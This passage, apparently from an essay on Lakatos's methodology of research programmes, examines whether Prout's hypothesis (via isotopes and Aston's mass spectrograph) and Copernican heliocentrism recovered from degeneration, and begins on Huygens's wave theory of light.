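y² / x = (b²B² / aE) × (e / m)

In Thomson's method, atoms with the same charge and mass hit the photographic plate along a single parabola, whatever their speed, and atoms with a different mass form another. The method could therefore show each kind of atom separately, whereas a chemist's balance can give only the average weight of an enormous number of atoms. According to Aston, these sharp curves were the first experimental proof that the atoms of an element weigh even approximately the same. Chemists had preferred Dalton's identical atoms to Prout's whole numbers for most of a century without such evidence.

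In November 1912 Thomson analysed some of the lighter gases in air. Neon, whose atomic weight was known to be 20.2, produced a strong line, and a fainter line appeared at 22. He first suspected carbon dioxide, which has a molecular weight of 44 and would appear at 22 if it carried a double charge. But when he removed the carbon dioxide with liquid air, the line at 22 was as bright as before. He then considered a compound of neon and hydrogen.

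Francis Aston, Thomson's assistant, tried to separate the two components. He put neon through about 3,000 rounds of fractionation over cold charcoal, but its density did not change. He then let it diffuse repeatedly through pieces of clay pipe, which lighter atoms pass through slightly faster. He lost his lightest sample in an accident after dozens of rounds, but he finished with two portions whose densities corresponded to atomic weights of 20.15 and 20.28. Hughes (2009) explains in *Making isotopes matter* that Aston at first thought he had found a new element, "meta-neon". Soddy publicised the result as a case of isotopes.

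### Aston's mass spectrograph

After the First World War, Aston built a more accurate instrument, the mass spectrograph, to find out whether the lighter kind of neon weighed 20.2 or something less. An electric field spread the beam, and a magnetic field then bent it the other way, so that atoms of the same mass met at one point on a photographic plate even if their speeds differed. The instrument produced sharp lines and measured masses to about one part in a thousand.

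He could compare two masses by keeping the magnetic field constant and changing the voltage until the second line fell exactly where the first had been. The masses are then inversely proportional to the voltages. Carbon at 320 volts, for example, falls in the same place as oxygen at 240 volts, because 12 × 320 = 16 × 240.

Neon turned out to have atoms of weight 20.00 and 22.00. A nine-to-one mixture of the two gives the known average of 20.2, a weight that no neon atom has. In December 1919, after analysing chlorine and mercury as well, Aston wrote to a friend that he was living "in a state of wild excitement" because every mass he had measured with certainty was a whole number. This became his whole-number rule, that if oxygen is 16, every kind of atom weighs a whole number to within experimental accuracy. By early 1920 he had found one exception, hydrogen.

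The rule implied that elements with fractional atomic weights were mixtures. Arthur Dempster in Chicago found that magnesium, at 24.32, has isotopes of 24, 25 and 26. Aston found that potassium, at 39.10, is mostly 39 with a little 41. Caesium was a harder test because its accepted weight of 132.81 suggested a lighter isotope, but after the longest exposure he could manage, Aston saw only one line, at 133. If caesium had only one kind of atom, the chemists' figure had to be too low. The tables in *Atomic weights* (Holden, 1996) give the 1959 value as 132.91, as expected for a single isotope slightly lighter than 133. Beryllium also seemed to have a single isotope, at 9, and its accepted weight fell from 9.1 to 9.013. Prout's supporters had hoped for decades to show that the analysts' figures were wrong in this way.

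Some of Prout's apparent successes were accidents. Bromine's atomic weight of 79.92 is close to 80, but Aston found that bromine is a nearly equal mixture of isotopes of weight 79 and 81, with none of weight 80. Silver, whose atomic weight is close to 108, is a similar mixture of 107 and 109. The pattern Strutt found was real, because many lighter elements consist almost entirely of one isotope, but silver would also have counted in Prout's favour in a calculation like his.

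### How chlorine comes to weigh 35.45

Aston's plates showed chlorine at 35 and 37. They also showed lines at 17.5 and 18.5, where atoms of those weights would appear if they carried a double charge, and at 36 and 38, where each had combined with a hydrogen atom. (Thomson said in 1920 that he did not believe the chlorine results.)

If a fraction f of chlorine atoms have a weight of 37 and the rest have a weight of 35, the average is

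35(1 − f) + 37f = 35 + 2f

An average of 35.46 requires f to be 0.23. Later measurements gave proportions of about 76 to 24, which would make the average 35.48, slightly too high. The difference arises because the isotopes do not weigh exactly 35 and 37. Using their modern values of 34.97 and 36.97 gives the right answer:

0.76 × 34.97 + 0.24 × 36.97 = 35.45

Chlorine's atomic weight is nearly halfway between two whole numbers only because about a quarter of its atoms are two units heavier than the rest. Marignac's half units fitted the number but had nothing to do with its cause. Purer chemicals had not brought the weight any closer to a whole number because ordinary chemical purification removes other elements but leaves the proportions of the isotopes almost unchanged.

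### Hydrogen is the wrong unit

Hydrogen weighs 1.008 on the scale where oxygen is 16. If a helium atom were simply four hydrogen atoms, it would weigh 4.032, but Aston measured it as 4.00, about 0.7 per cent less.

Aston explained this as an effect of "packing", in which electric charges lose mass when they are very close together. In the modern explanation, a nucleus gives off energy E as it forms, and its mass falls by E/c², where c is the speed of light. Pulling the nucleus apart would take the same energy, called its binding energy. A hydrogen nucleus is a single particle, so it has no binding energy and loses no mass. Nuclei from carbon upwards all lose roughly 0.8 to 0.9 per cent. A unit defined as a sixteenth of the mass of an oxygen atom already includes a loss of about that size, so the other weights come out close to whole numbers.

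Prout had therefore chosen the one element that cannot serve as the unit. With hydrogen as 1, an ordinary oxygen atom weighs 15.87 and the lighter kind of chlorine atom 34.70, so the multiples hypothesis fails for single atoms as well as for the averages chemists measured. Marignac guessed correctly that binding the primordial matter into atoms might change its weight.

Prout's other claim, that the elements are made of hydrogen, seemed more plausible in 1922. Physicists then thought that a nucleus contained protons, which are hydrogen nuclei, and some electrons. On that view, a chlorine atom of weight 35 had 35 protons and 35 electrons in all, the ingredients of 35 hydrogen atoms. Aston wrote that this would be "Prout's theory in the language of modern physics" if the masses simply added up, though he knew they did not.

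Ten years later James Chadwick discovered the neutron, an uncharged particle slightly heavier than a hydrogen atom. Physicists came to regard it as a particle in its own right rather than a proton and an electron stuck together. The nucleus of the lighter chlorine isotope has 17 protons and 18 neutrons, so more than half of its particles are not hydrogen nuclei.

| Claim | Modern answer |
|---|---|
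| Every element's atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's | False: chlorine's is about 35.2 times hydrogen's |
| Every single atom weighs a whole-number multiple of a hydrogen atom | False: the lighter chlorine atom weighs 34.70 times as much |
| All atoms are made of hydrogen | False: nearly all nuclei also contain neutrons |
| Atoms of all elements are made of the same few kinds of particle | True |

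The only true claim in the table is also the vaguest, and it did not originate with Prout. He admitted that his opinion about a first matter was "not altogether new", and *Elements and Atoms* traces the idea back to antiquity. He was also unsure that hydrogen was the only ingredient. Most of his atomic weights were divisible by four, which made him wonder whether everything was made of hydrogen and oxygen.

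### Was it the same programme?

If Prout's programme recovered, the later work should have shared its hard core and plan, and some of the later researchers should have learned from Prout's supporters or used their methods.

Lakatos described Prout's programme as based on the idea that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms. If that was its hard core, the programme looked promising for about a decade after 1919, then failed for good when Chadwick discovered the neutron. A historian could instead define the programme by the part that survived, the claim that all elements have common ingredients, but the ancient Greeks also held that view, so this definition would include them in Prout's programme.

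The plans were different too. According to Lakatos, Prout's supporters aimed to overthrow the methods chemists used to purify their substances. Boltwood and Soddy were trying to put the radioactive elements in order, and Thomson wanted to understand positive electricity. Aston had built his instrument to settle a question about neon, and in 1919 he was astonished to find whole numbers. His reaction is good evidence that he was not following Prout's plan, because a follower of Prout would have expected them.

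Hughes argues that Aston gave isotopes a history beginning with Prout only afterwards, in his 1922 book, and the letters Hughes quotes from the preceding years support this. Still, Aston's first diffusion apparatus was much like one that William Ramsay and Norman Collie had described in 1896 in their work on argon and helium, and Ramsay had at first thought he had separated helium into lighter and heavier parts. Lakatos wrote that Prout's followers never dreamt of building machines to separate elements by physical means, but Ramsay came close, if he counts as a follower. Crookes pioneered research on electrical discharges in gases, on which the study of positive rays depended, and this work did more to explain fractional atomic weights than his years of fractionating yttria.

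By these criteria, Prout's programme did not recover. A different programme, the study of radioactivity and the nucleus, explained the pattern Prout had noticed and arrived at a rule that sounds like his.

Lakatos might have disagreed. He treated the idea that one element can have several kinds of atom as a creative shift within Prout's programme, made by Rutherford's school, but admitted that it was "only a side-result of progress in a different, indeed, distant research programme". By his own standards, such a step is a mark of degeneration, because Prout's plan did not suggest it and it only caught up with a rival's discoveries. One could reply that nuclear physics was not a rival, since it was not competing with Prout's hypothesis. Even so, the successful predictions about lead came from nuclear physics, and Prout's programme deserves credit for them only if it deserves credit for any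 discovery that resembles its slogan.

### What persistence contributed

People working on other problems partly vindicated Prout's idea by removing the anomaly, without needing help from his remaining supporters. If all of those supporters had given up in 1860, when Stas published his measurements, Boltwood would still have been unable to separate ionium from thorium, and Thomson would still have found two lines for neon. Isotopes could have been discovered through either radioactivity or positive rays, although Aston thought that positive rays alone would have taken much longer.

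Believers in Prout's hypothesis did not find the outside help any sooner either. Eugen Goldstein discovered positive rays in 1886, the same year that Crookes proposed that atomic weights were averages. Twenty-six years later, Thomson became the first to see two kinds of atom in one element with these rays, though he was not looking for them.

The best evidence for the supporters' contribution is the accuracy of the atomic weights. Holden credits Prout's "law" with prompting a major effort to measure them, which lasted the rest of the century. In Prout's day, Berzelius's figure of 35.3 for chlorine could be attributed to error. By 1895 the accepted value was 35.45, within 0.01 of the 1959 figure, and nobody could reasonably hope that the true value was 35 or 36. The lead experiments also depended on this tradition of measurement, because Richards and Hönigschmid had to detect differences of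 half a per cent or less. Soddy later compared the old measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty. That was ungenerous, because chemists had confirmed his own prediction about lead by measuring such averages.

But this work only required people to test Prout's hypothesis, which they could do without still believing it. Stas kept measuring after he had rejected it, and his results did more than anyone's to show how serious the anomaly was. Chemists also needed good atomic weights for their analyses and, from 1869, for arranging the periodic table.

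In 1910 Soddy immediately saw that isotopes could explain the fractional weights. Prout's supporters may also have helped by keeping the question alive, but Soddy hardly needed them, because every chemist had a copy of the standard table of atomic weights, which showed dozens of values close to whole numbers alongside exceptions such as chlorine's 35.46.

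## Heliocentric astronomy and the test of novel prediction

Heliocentric, or sun-centred, astronomy is a more promising example of a recovery than Prout's hypothesis. Prout's hypothesis was false, and people who were not working on it discovered what was right about it. The earth does go round the sun, and astronomers who believed this did much of the work of establishing it. People also seem to have abandoned the idea and then returned to it, since a Greek astronomer had proposed it about 1,800 years before Copernicus published his theory.

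### Aristarchus's lost book

Aristarchus of Samos lived from about 310 to 230 BC, according to *From Aristarchus to Diophantus*, the second volume of Thomas Heath's history of Greek mathematics. His book on the moving earth is lost. The best evidence for it is a few lines by Archimedes in *The Sand Reckoner*, where he calculates how many grains of sand would fill the universe. Archimedes reports that Aristarchus supposed that the sun and the stars stay still, that the earth travels round the sun in a circle, and that the universe is many times larger than astronomers thought.

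He needed the large universe because of stellar parallax. When someone walks past a nearby tree, it seems to shift against the distant hills. If the earth moves round a wide circle, the stars should likewise seem to shift over the year. Nobody could see this shift, so either the earth stood still or the stars were extremely far away.

Few people are known to have agreed with Aristarchus. *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, in Physics Today, recounts that about a century later the astronomer Seleucus declared the earth's motion a fact and not just a hypothesis. It also repeats the story that the Stoic philosopher Cleanthes thought the idea impious. The philosopher Vincenzo Crupi, in his chapter of Frigg, Alexander and colleagues' *Proofs and Research Programmes* (2025), mentions research suggesting that this story rests on a misreading of the Greek text.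 A more ordinary reason for the lack of interest is that, in Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall because they move towards the centre of the universe, where the earth is. No surviving evidence shows that Aristarchus had another explanation.

Historians disagree about what Aristarchus proposed. Archimedes mentions only the earth's motion, and the historian Christián Carman argues that Aristarchus may have left the other planets circling the earth. In that case his theory had the drawbacks of Copernicus's and none of its advantages. Intellectual Mathematics' *Notes on "the difference between Pre-Copernican and Copernican heliocentrism"* objects that nobody would write a book in favour of a theory that had only drawbacks. Aristarchus also wrote a surviving work on the sizes of the sun and moon, and may have reasoned that small bodies should go round big ones. Lucio Russo, a physicist and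 historian, claims that leading Greek astronomers accepted the theory and that it disappeared only when astronomical research broke off for about two centuries. His evidence includes a passage in which the Roman writer Seneca compares planets that seem to stop with ships that seem to stand still under full sail. Crupi finds Russo's account attractive but admits that it is far from the mainstream view.

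Feyerabend, in *Against Method*, used the idea that the earth moves to argue that scientists should be free to take ideas from anywhere, including the distant past. He wrote that after Aristotle and Ptolemy the idea landed "on the rubbish heap of history", until Copernicus picked it up and used it to overthrow the theories that had defeated it. He concluded that people drop theories long before those theories have had a chance to show their virtues.

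The example of Aristarchus supports the claim that a discarded idea can be right. But it cannot show that a degenerating programme recovered, because all that remains is a report of one lost book and the name of one later supporter. Nobody knows what his theory predicted about the planets or whether anyone revised it, so at most it was dormant. The idea survived over the centuries because people copied books that mentioned it, not because a line of followers kept it going. Copernicus knew of Aristarchus and named him in his manuscript, though he cut the passage before publication.

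### How Ptolemy and Copernicus explained the planets

Both theories had to explain why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. From night to night, a planet usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but every so often it stops, moves westwards for some weeks, then stops again and resumes its eastward drift. Astronomers call the backward motion retrogression. Mars does this about every 780 days, always around opposition, when it is opposite the sun in the sky and looks brightest.

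Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, kept the earth still and had each planet move on two circles. The planet goes round a small circle, the epicycle, and the centre of the epicycle goes round a large circle that encloses the earth. When the planet is on the inner part of its epicycle, the small circle carries it backwards faster than the large one carries it forwards, so from the earth it appears to reverse. To match the observed speeds, Ptolemy placed the earth slightly off the centre of the large circle and chose another point, the equant, from which the centre of the epicycle would seem to move at a constant rate.

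Nicolaus Copernicus (1473–1543), a Polish church official, sketched his alternative in a short manuscript, the *Commentariolus*, and published it in full in *De revolutionibus* in 1543. In his system the earth spins once a day and goes round the sun once a year, as one planet among others. Retrogression is then an illusion. The earth moves faster than Mars, and when it overtakes Mars on the inside, Mars seems to slip backwards, as a slower car does when seen from a faster one. This happens at opposition because the earth is then passing between Mars and the sun. Mars is also nearest the earth at that point, which is why it is bright.

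Copernicus objected strongly to the equant. Greek astronomers wanted to explain everything in the heavens by combining circular motions at constant speed. Lakatos regarded this aim as the positive heuristic that Ptolemy and Copernicus shared, and the equant as a breach of it. Copernicus got rid of equants but had to replace them with small extra circles.

### Mars's year and Venus's distance

With the sun-centred model, astronomers can calculate things that nobody on earth can see directly, such as the length of Mars's year.

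Suppose that Mars is at opposition today and again in 780 days. Between the two dates the earth has gained exactly one lap on Mars. The earth takes 365.25 days per lap, so it has completed 780 ÷ 365.25 = 2.1355 laps. Mars has therefore completed 1.1355 laps, and each has taken 780 ÷ 1.1355 = 687 days. In general, for a planet further from the sun than the earth,

1 / planet's year = 1 / earth's year − 1 / interval between oppositions

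A planet closer to the sun overtakes the earth, so the minus sign becomes a plus. Venus passes the earth every 584 days, which makes its year 225 days.

The figure of 687 days was already known. In Ptolemy's model it is the time the centre of Mars's epicycle takes to go round the large circle, and he could find it by watching Mars go round the sky many times. In 79 years, Mars goes round the sky 42 times and retrogresses 37 times, and 42 + 37 = 79. In Ptolemy's model these are two separate motions, and their sum happens to match the number of times the sun goes round. In Copernicus's model the sum has to be 79, because the earth completes 79 orbits while Mars completes 42 and so must overtake Mars 37 times.

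The distance of Venus comes from a single angle. Venus never strays far from the sun in the sky, and at its greatest elongation the angle between them is about 46 degrees. At that moment the line from the earth to Venus just touches Venus's orbit, so it makes a right angle with the line from Venus to the sun. The earth, Venus and the sun form a right-angled triangle in which the longest side is the earth's distance from the sun. If that distance is 1, Venus's distance from the sun is

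sin 46° = 0.72

Modern measurements also give 0.72. Ptolemy too made the radius of Venus's epicycle 0.72 of the radius of its large circle. But for him this was only a ratio between two circles belonging to Venus, and he could have doubled both without changing what anyone saw. Copernicus made the earth's orbit the common measure, which fixed the relative distances of all the planets.

### Sixty-seven years with little to show

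Accuracy was not a reason to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy. Lakatos cited the historian Owen Gingerich, who found that Ptolemy's positions for Mars were sometimes wrong by nearly 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full moon, and that Copernicus's were nearly as bad. Tycho Brahe, who made the most precise observations before the telescope, sometimes found the older Ptolemaic tables more accurate than the Copernican ones.

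The new system was not clearly simpler, either. Gingerich recalculated the standard medieval tables and found that they used only one epicycle for each planet, not the epicycles on epicycles that astronomers are popularly said to have added to rescue Ptolemy. *Lakatos, Parameter Determination, and the End of Infallibilism* calls it a myth that Copernicus cut the number of circles from about eighty to thirty-four, and points out that it is hard to tell how many his final system had. The centre of his system was an empty point near the sun, rather than the sun itself.

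The historian Robert Westman found only ten people who accepted the main claims of Copernicus's theory between 1543 and 1600. Others used his mathematics and ignored his cosmology. Erasmus Reinhold, a professor at Wittenberg, based a set of planetary tables on Copernicus's mathematics in 1551 and praised the removal of the equant, but showed no interest in whether the earth moves.

Singham (2007), in *Copernican myths*, rejects the familiar explanation that people resisted the theory because it hurt human pride. They had good scientific objections.

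One objection to the earth's motion concerned falling bodies. If the earth spins once a day, the ground in Rome moves eastwards at more than 300 metres a second. According to the physics taught at the time, nothing would carry a dropped stone along with the ground, so a stone that took two seconds to fall from a 20-metre tower should land over 600 metres to the west. It actually lands at the foot of the tower because it keeps the sideways motion it had at the top, but Copernicus had no worked-out theory of motion that implied this. Galileo argued for it at length in 1632.

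The lack of visible parallax was a problem for Copernicus, as it had been for Aristarchus, and Tycho made it worse. He could measure angles to about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, and he found no parallax. He also believed that a star of middling brightness looks about one arcminute wide. If the earth's orbit would look less than one arcminute wide from the star, and the star looks one arcminute wide from here, the star must be wider than the orbit, which makes it more than 200 times as wide as the sun. Christoph Rothmann, one of the few Copernicans, replied that this was not absurd, since God could make stars as large as he liked. Nobody in 1590 knew that the stars' apparent width is an effect of the eye, the air and the way light spreads.

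In 1588 Tycho published a system in which the earth stands still, the sun and moon go round it, and all the other planets go round the sun. As seen from the earth, the planets move just as they do in Copernicus's system, because only the body that stays still has changed. Tycho's system explains retrogressions in the same way and gives Venus the same relative distance from the sun. It required no parallax, no gigantic stars and no new physics of falling bodies. Mars's orbit had to cut through the sun's, which would have been impossible if solid spheres carried the planets, but Tycho had studied the comet of 1577 and concluded that there were no such spheres.

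### From the telescope to Bessel

The first new observation to favour Copernicus over Ptolemy came from the telescope. In Ptolemy's system Venus always stays between the earth and the sun's path, so its sunlit side faces mostly away from the earth, and it should never look more than a crescent. In Copernicus's system it also passes behind the sun, where it should look small and nearly round. In late 1610 Galileo watched Venus change from a small, nearly round disc to a half-disc and then to a large crescent. His former pupil Benedetto Castelli wrote to him that December, before Galileo had announced the result openly, that Venus should show such phases if Copernicus was right. This was a novel fact in Lakatos's original sense, because the established theory ruled it out and nobody had seen it. (Lakatos gave the date as 1616.)

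It did not rule out Tycho's system, in which Venus also goes round the sun. The table shows how well the three systems accounted for the main observations of the time.

| Observation | Ptolemy | Tycho | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars retrogresses only at opposition | Needs a special setting of the epicycle | Follows from the arrangement | Follows from the arrangement |
| Stars show no visible parallax | Expected | Expected | Needs extremely distant stars |
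| Stones land at the foot of the tower | Expected | Expected | Needs a new physics |
| Venus goes through all its phases | Ruled out | Expected | Expected |

Johannes Kepler, a German mathematician, went to work for Tycho Brahe and inherited his observations. The best circular orbit he could find for Mars was still off by eight arcminutes. Earlier astronomers would have accepted that error, but Kepler knew Tycho's measurements were too accurate to explain it. In 1609 he announced that Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that it speeds up as it approaches the sun. The tables he based on these laws in 1627 were far more accurate than any before them. He also predicted that Mercury would pass across the face of the sun on 7 November 1631. Pierre Gassendi watched it happen from Paris, the first time anyone had seen such a transit.

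In 1619 Kepler had also found a rule connecting the planets' years with their distances. If T is a planet's year in earth years and a is its average distance from the sun, with the earth's distance as 1, then

T² = a³

For Mars, T is 687 ÷ 365.25 = 1.88 and a is 1.52, so both sides come to about 3.5. For Venus, T is 0.615 and a is 0.723, which gives 0.378 on both sides. The earth also fits, with 1 on each side, as one would expect if it is a planet. In Tycho's arrangement, it is a coincidence that the sun's yearly trip round the earth obeys the same rule as the planets' trips round the sun.

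Newton's theory of gravitation explained Kepler's laws in 1687, and by then most astronomers had stopped arguing about whether the earth moves. Direct evidence came later. In the 1720s James Bradley found that the stars shift slightly during the year because of the earth's speed. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a parallax of about 0.3 arcseconds for a faint star called 61 Cygni. An arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute, so the shift was about 200 times too small for Tycho to have seen. Copernicus had been right that the stars are very far away, but no one confirmed his prediction for 295 years. Lakatos noted that the discovery had very little effect, and used this against the view that scientists decide between theories by a crucial experiment. On that view, accepting the earth's motion before 1838 would have been irrational.

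### Zahar's definition of a novel fact

Lakatos's original definition is also awkward here, because it counts only facts that nobody expected beforehand as novel. By that standard, Copernicus's theory had no confirmed novel prediction until Galileo looked at Venus. Kepler and Galileo had by then supported the theory for more than ten years, apparently without good reason. In a 1973 paper written with Elie Zahar, Lakatos called this conclusion "rather unwelcome".

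Zahar had already suggested a different definition. *On Novel Facts* describes his complaint that Lakatos wavered between requiring strict prediction and giving some credit for new explanations of old results. For Zahar, a fact is novel for a theory if the scientist did not use it, or set out to explain it, when constructing the theory, even if people had long known the fact. His main example was the long-known drift in Mercury's orbit, which he thought had played no part in the design of Einstein's theory of gravitation and therefore strongly supported it.

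Zahar's definition makes sense as a rule about evidence. When a theory is designed to fit a known fact, the fit adds no support for the theory because it was built in. A fit with a fact that played no part in the theory's design is surprising, and so is some evidence for the theory. Zahar devised the definition to settle a question about Einstein, not Copernicus, so he cannot have chosen it to produce a convenient verdict on the Copernican case.

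Lakatos and Zahar began with a rough model in which the planets move at constant speeds in circles round the sun. They argued that several well-known facts follow from it without further adjustment:

- Planets stop and go backwards.
- Venus and Mercury always stay near the sun in the sky, because their orbits lie inside the earth's.
- Planets that can appear opposite the sun retrogress at intervals of more than a year. The observed intervals are 780 days for Mars, 399 for Jupiter and 378 for Saturn.
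- Each planet's motion, as described from the earth, includes a component that matches the sun's.

Ptolemy's system also accounted for these facts, but only because he had built them in. To keep Venus near the sun, for instance, he stipulated that the centre of its epicycle always lies on the line from the earth to the sun.

Lakatos and Zahar illustrated the point with an imaginary story. In 1520, two astronomers live under skies so cloudy that nobody there has ever noticed a retrogression, the apparent backward motion of a planet. One proposes that the planets circle the sun, and the other that they circle the earth. Then a report of retrogressions arrives from the Mediterranean. It dramatically confirms the first astronomer's theory and refutes the second's, so the second astronomer must start adding epicycles. Lakatos and Zahar concluded that Copernicus's theory was superior from the start,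 and that Kepler and Galileo had good objective reasons to accept it.

### Thomason's objections and Ptolemy's distances

In 1992 the philosopher Neil Thomason replied that Zahar's definition does not support this conclusion when applied to the actual history. Because Copernicus did not live under permanent cloud, he knew that planets retrogress and that Venus stays near the sun. Any astronomer proposing a new system would have wanted to explain both facts, so neither is novel by Zahar's own test. The imaginary rival is too weak, because its plain circles resemble a Greek theory from five centuries before Ptolemy. Thomason also complained that Lakatos and Zahar left Tycho out of the comparison and did not look for facts that would be novel for a theory with a stationary earth.

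Thomason did allow some facts to count in favour of Copernicus's theory. Mars goes further backwards across the sky than Jupiter, and Jupiter further than Saturn. In Copernicus's system this is because more distant planets shift less when the earth overtakes them, just as distant hills shift less than nearby trees when seen from a moving train. Thomason thought this pattern had no obvious connection to the structure of the universe, so Copernicus probably had not designed his theory to explain it. That leaves some support for the theory, but much less than Lakatos and Zahar claimed.

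Lakatos and Zahar had also claimed that Copernicus could work out the planets' distances and, wrongly, that Ptolemy could not. Most of the philosophers who debated this in the early 1980s took it for granted that Ptolemy had no method, but he gave one in a later work, *Planetary Hypotheses*. He assumed that there is no empty space between the planets, so that each planet's zone starts where the previous one ends. He knew the moon's distance and the proportions of each planet's circles, so he could stack the zones outwards. Venus's zone ended at 1,079 earth radii. Separately, he had used eclipses to calculate the sun's nearest distance as 1,160 earth radii. The two figures did not have to be so close, so a supporter could fairly have called their agreement a success for his system.

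Lakatos and Zahar dismissed the no-gaps assumption in a footnote as ad hoc, false and, within Ptolemy's programme, impossible to test. It is false, but it was not ad hoc, because philosophers had believed that nature contains no empty space long before anyone tried to derive distances from that idea. It was also testable when combined with the eclipse measurement, since the zones might have overlapped badly or left a huge gap.

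Copernicus's distances have a different weakness as evidence. They turned out to be right, but nobody could check them in 1543 or 1600, so they were extra content and therefore theoretical progress, but not yet a confirmed prediction. Tycho's system also gave the same relative distances.

### Crupi's defence

Many historians and philosophers have concluded that the early Copernicans were right by luck. The philosopher Wesley Salmon judged that Tycho's system was clearly the best available until Newton. Crupi defends Lakatos and Zahar against this view, but with a new definition of novelty that depends only on which claims follow from which, not on what Copernicus had in mind. Historians can rarely find out what a scientist had in mind, and a definition based on intentions might not count Mercury's orbit as a novel prediction of Einstein's theory, since Einstein may well have hoped to explain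 it.

An observed fact strongly confirms a theory if the theory's central claims do not imply it by themselves but do imply it when combined with another, independent observed fact. For example, Mars can appear 90 degrees or more from the sun in the sky. Combined with the rough sun-centred model, this observation implies that Mars's orbit is outside the earth's, and therefore that Mars always retrogresses at opposition, which is also observed. The central claims of Ptolemy's theory, that the earth is still and that the planets go round it on a few combined circles, do not link these two observations, because they allow an epicycle to turn at any rate.

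Crupi lists nine such facts, including which planets retrogress more often and which retrogress further. Counting nine slightly overstates the support, because in each of two pairs he derives both facts from the same reasoning, run in opposite directions. By the same test, he says, a change in the shape of Mars's disc before and after opposition would strongly confirm the geocentric theory, though the sun-centred theory also implies it.

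At least one early Copernican seems to have reasoned this way. In 1581 the Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius argued that Copernicus's success was no surprise, because a clever person can always find false premises that lead to true conclusions. Kepler answered him in his first book, in 1596. He wrote that someone who puts the sun at the centre can "infer one phenomenon from another", and that only Copernicus gave the reasons for things that other astronomers merely wondered at. This is close to Crupi's definition, and Kepler wrote it fourteen years before the phases of Venus were observed.

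Crupi's result depends on what he puts into each theory's hard core, as his treatment of Tycho shows. He treats Tycho's system as a version of Ptolemy's, because moving the sun to the centre of Venus's and Mercury's epicycles turns one into the other without changing the planets' paths round the earth. But those paths are the same in Copernicus's system too. One could equally well give Tycho's theory its own hard core: the earth stands still, the sun goes round it, and the other planets go round the sun in order of their periods. All the bodies then move relative to one another as they do in Copernicus's model, so these claims imply the same nine facts.

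Crupi could reply that Tycho came forty-five years later and took the arrangement from Copernicus. That is a good reason to credit Copernicus, and by Lakatos's standards it counts against Tycho's programme. But an astronomer in 1600 who wanted to know whether the earth moves needed evidence that distinguished the two theories. The nine facts supported a claim both theories made, that the other planets go round the sun.

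The evidence that did separate them mostly favoured Tycho. *Lakatos, Parameter Determination, and the End of Infallibilism* adds a third astronomer to the story of the cloudy skies, who spends six months looking for stellar parallax and finds none. For him, a theory with a stationary earth has made a successful prediction, while the sun-centred theory has had to place the stars farther away to avoid a failed one. The paper also argues that astronomers at the time did not agree that a theory is better if it determines more of its own parameters. Many thought their job was to calculate positions, and they worried more about heliocentrism's conflict with physics.

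The same point helps with a puzzle that Crupi raises against his own side. Greek astronomers already knew most of the nine facts, so if these facts made the sun-centred theory better in 1543, they should have made it better in Aristarchus's day. Yet it found few followers then. Crupi is drawn to Russo's answer that it did find followers, while Carman answers that Aristarchus's theory left out the planets. But the puzzle arises only if the nine facts were enough to decide which theory to accept. In both periods, people could reasonably reject the sun-centred theory because they judged that strong evidence for a stationary earth outweighed a neat explanation of the planets.

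### A slow start

Copernicus's theory made some progress from the beginning, though less than Lakatos and Zahar claimed. It linked facts about the planets that Ptolemy had to assume separately. This was good evidence that the planets go round the sun, though few people recognised it. The evidence that the earth moves was poor until Kepler, so a sensible astronomer could have preferred Tycho's system until then.

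This history fits Lakatos's argument for protecting young programmes from established rivals, not a pattern of degeneration followed by recovery. By Lakatos's original definition, the programme had no confirmed novel prediction for its first sixty-seven years, but it also had no earlier success to decline from. Its supporters did not retreat from one failed version to another, as Prout's supporters did. Copernicus had assumed from the start that the stars were very distant, and this assumption, though it looks like an excuse, implied a small parallax that better instruments could detect.

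The best argument for a period of degeneration comes from Lakatos himself. He thought that the rough model of the *Commentariolus* was progressive, but that Copernicus then spent decades adding ad hoc circles to match everything Ptolemy could explain. He wrote that Kepler and Galileo went back to the point where the programme had stalled. If so, the decline lasted from the *Commentariolus* to Kepler's work on Mars, and Kepler ended it by looking for forces from the sun instead of combinations of circles. But this replaced Copernicus's plan, and Lakatos concluded that Kepler, Galileo and Newton had abandoned the Copernican programme rather than developed it. On that reading, they kept only its central claim, that the earth moves, so Kepler's success was not a recovery of the programme.

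Persistence mattered much more here than it did for Prout's hypothesis. Georg Joachim Rheticus, a young mathematician, visited Copernicus in 1539, published the first printed account of the theory and urged him to publish his book. Michael Maestlin, one of the few convinced Copernicans of the next generation, taught Kepler at Tübingen. Without these supporters, Kepler might never have tried to fit an orbit round the sun to Tycho's observations. Lakatos thought that someone of Copernicus's ability could have made the early progress at almost any time after Aristotle, which suggests that others might eventually have done the work, although nobody had in the previous 1,700 years.

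The supporters could not have succeeded alone, however. Kepler's data came from Tycho, who rejected the earth's motion and had measured the planets more carefully than any Copernican. The telescope came from Dutch spectacle-makers, and anyone who pointed one at Venus would have seen its phases. Keeping the theory alive in the sixteenth century also took little effort. About ten people did so, and most had other duties. Copernicus worked for his cathedral, and Maestlin went on teaching his students Ptolemy's astronomy.

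## The wave theory of light and the difference between neglect and degeneration

Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch mathematician and astronomer, published a wave theory of light in 1690. Most physicists of the next century thought light was a stream of particles, but by the early 1830s most accepted the wave theory. This gain in support counts as a recovery from degeneration only if the theory had been getting worse in the meantime.

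### What Huygens could derive

In *Treatise on light*, Huygens compared light with sound. A flame strikes the particles of an invisible medium, the ether, and each particle passes the blow on to its neighbours. Every particle that the wave reaches sends out a wavelet in all directions. The wavelets are too weak to see separately, but together they form a front, which is the wave that people see.

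This gave him the law of refraction. When a slanting wave enters glass, the end that enters first slows down while the other end is still in air, so the whole front swings round. If i is the angle at which the ray arrives, measured from the perpendicular, and r is the angle at which it continues, then

sin i / sin r = speed in air / speed in glass

The measured ratio for glass is about 3 to 2. Light that arrives at 45 degrees therefore continues at 28 degrees, and it should travel through glass at two-thirds of its speed in air.

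Huygens also explained why Iceland crystal, a clear form of calcite, makes things seen through it look double. He supposed that one set of wavelets spreads through the crystal as spheres and another as flattened spheres. He then worked out how light should behave in crystal cut along new planes. For example, a face cut at right angles to the crystal's axis should not bend a ray that meets it head-on, although the natural faces do. He cut and polished the pieces and found what he had calculated. These were confirmed novel predictions, and he wrote in his preface that evidence of this kind is especially strong.

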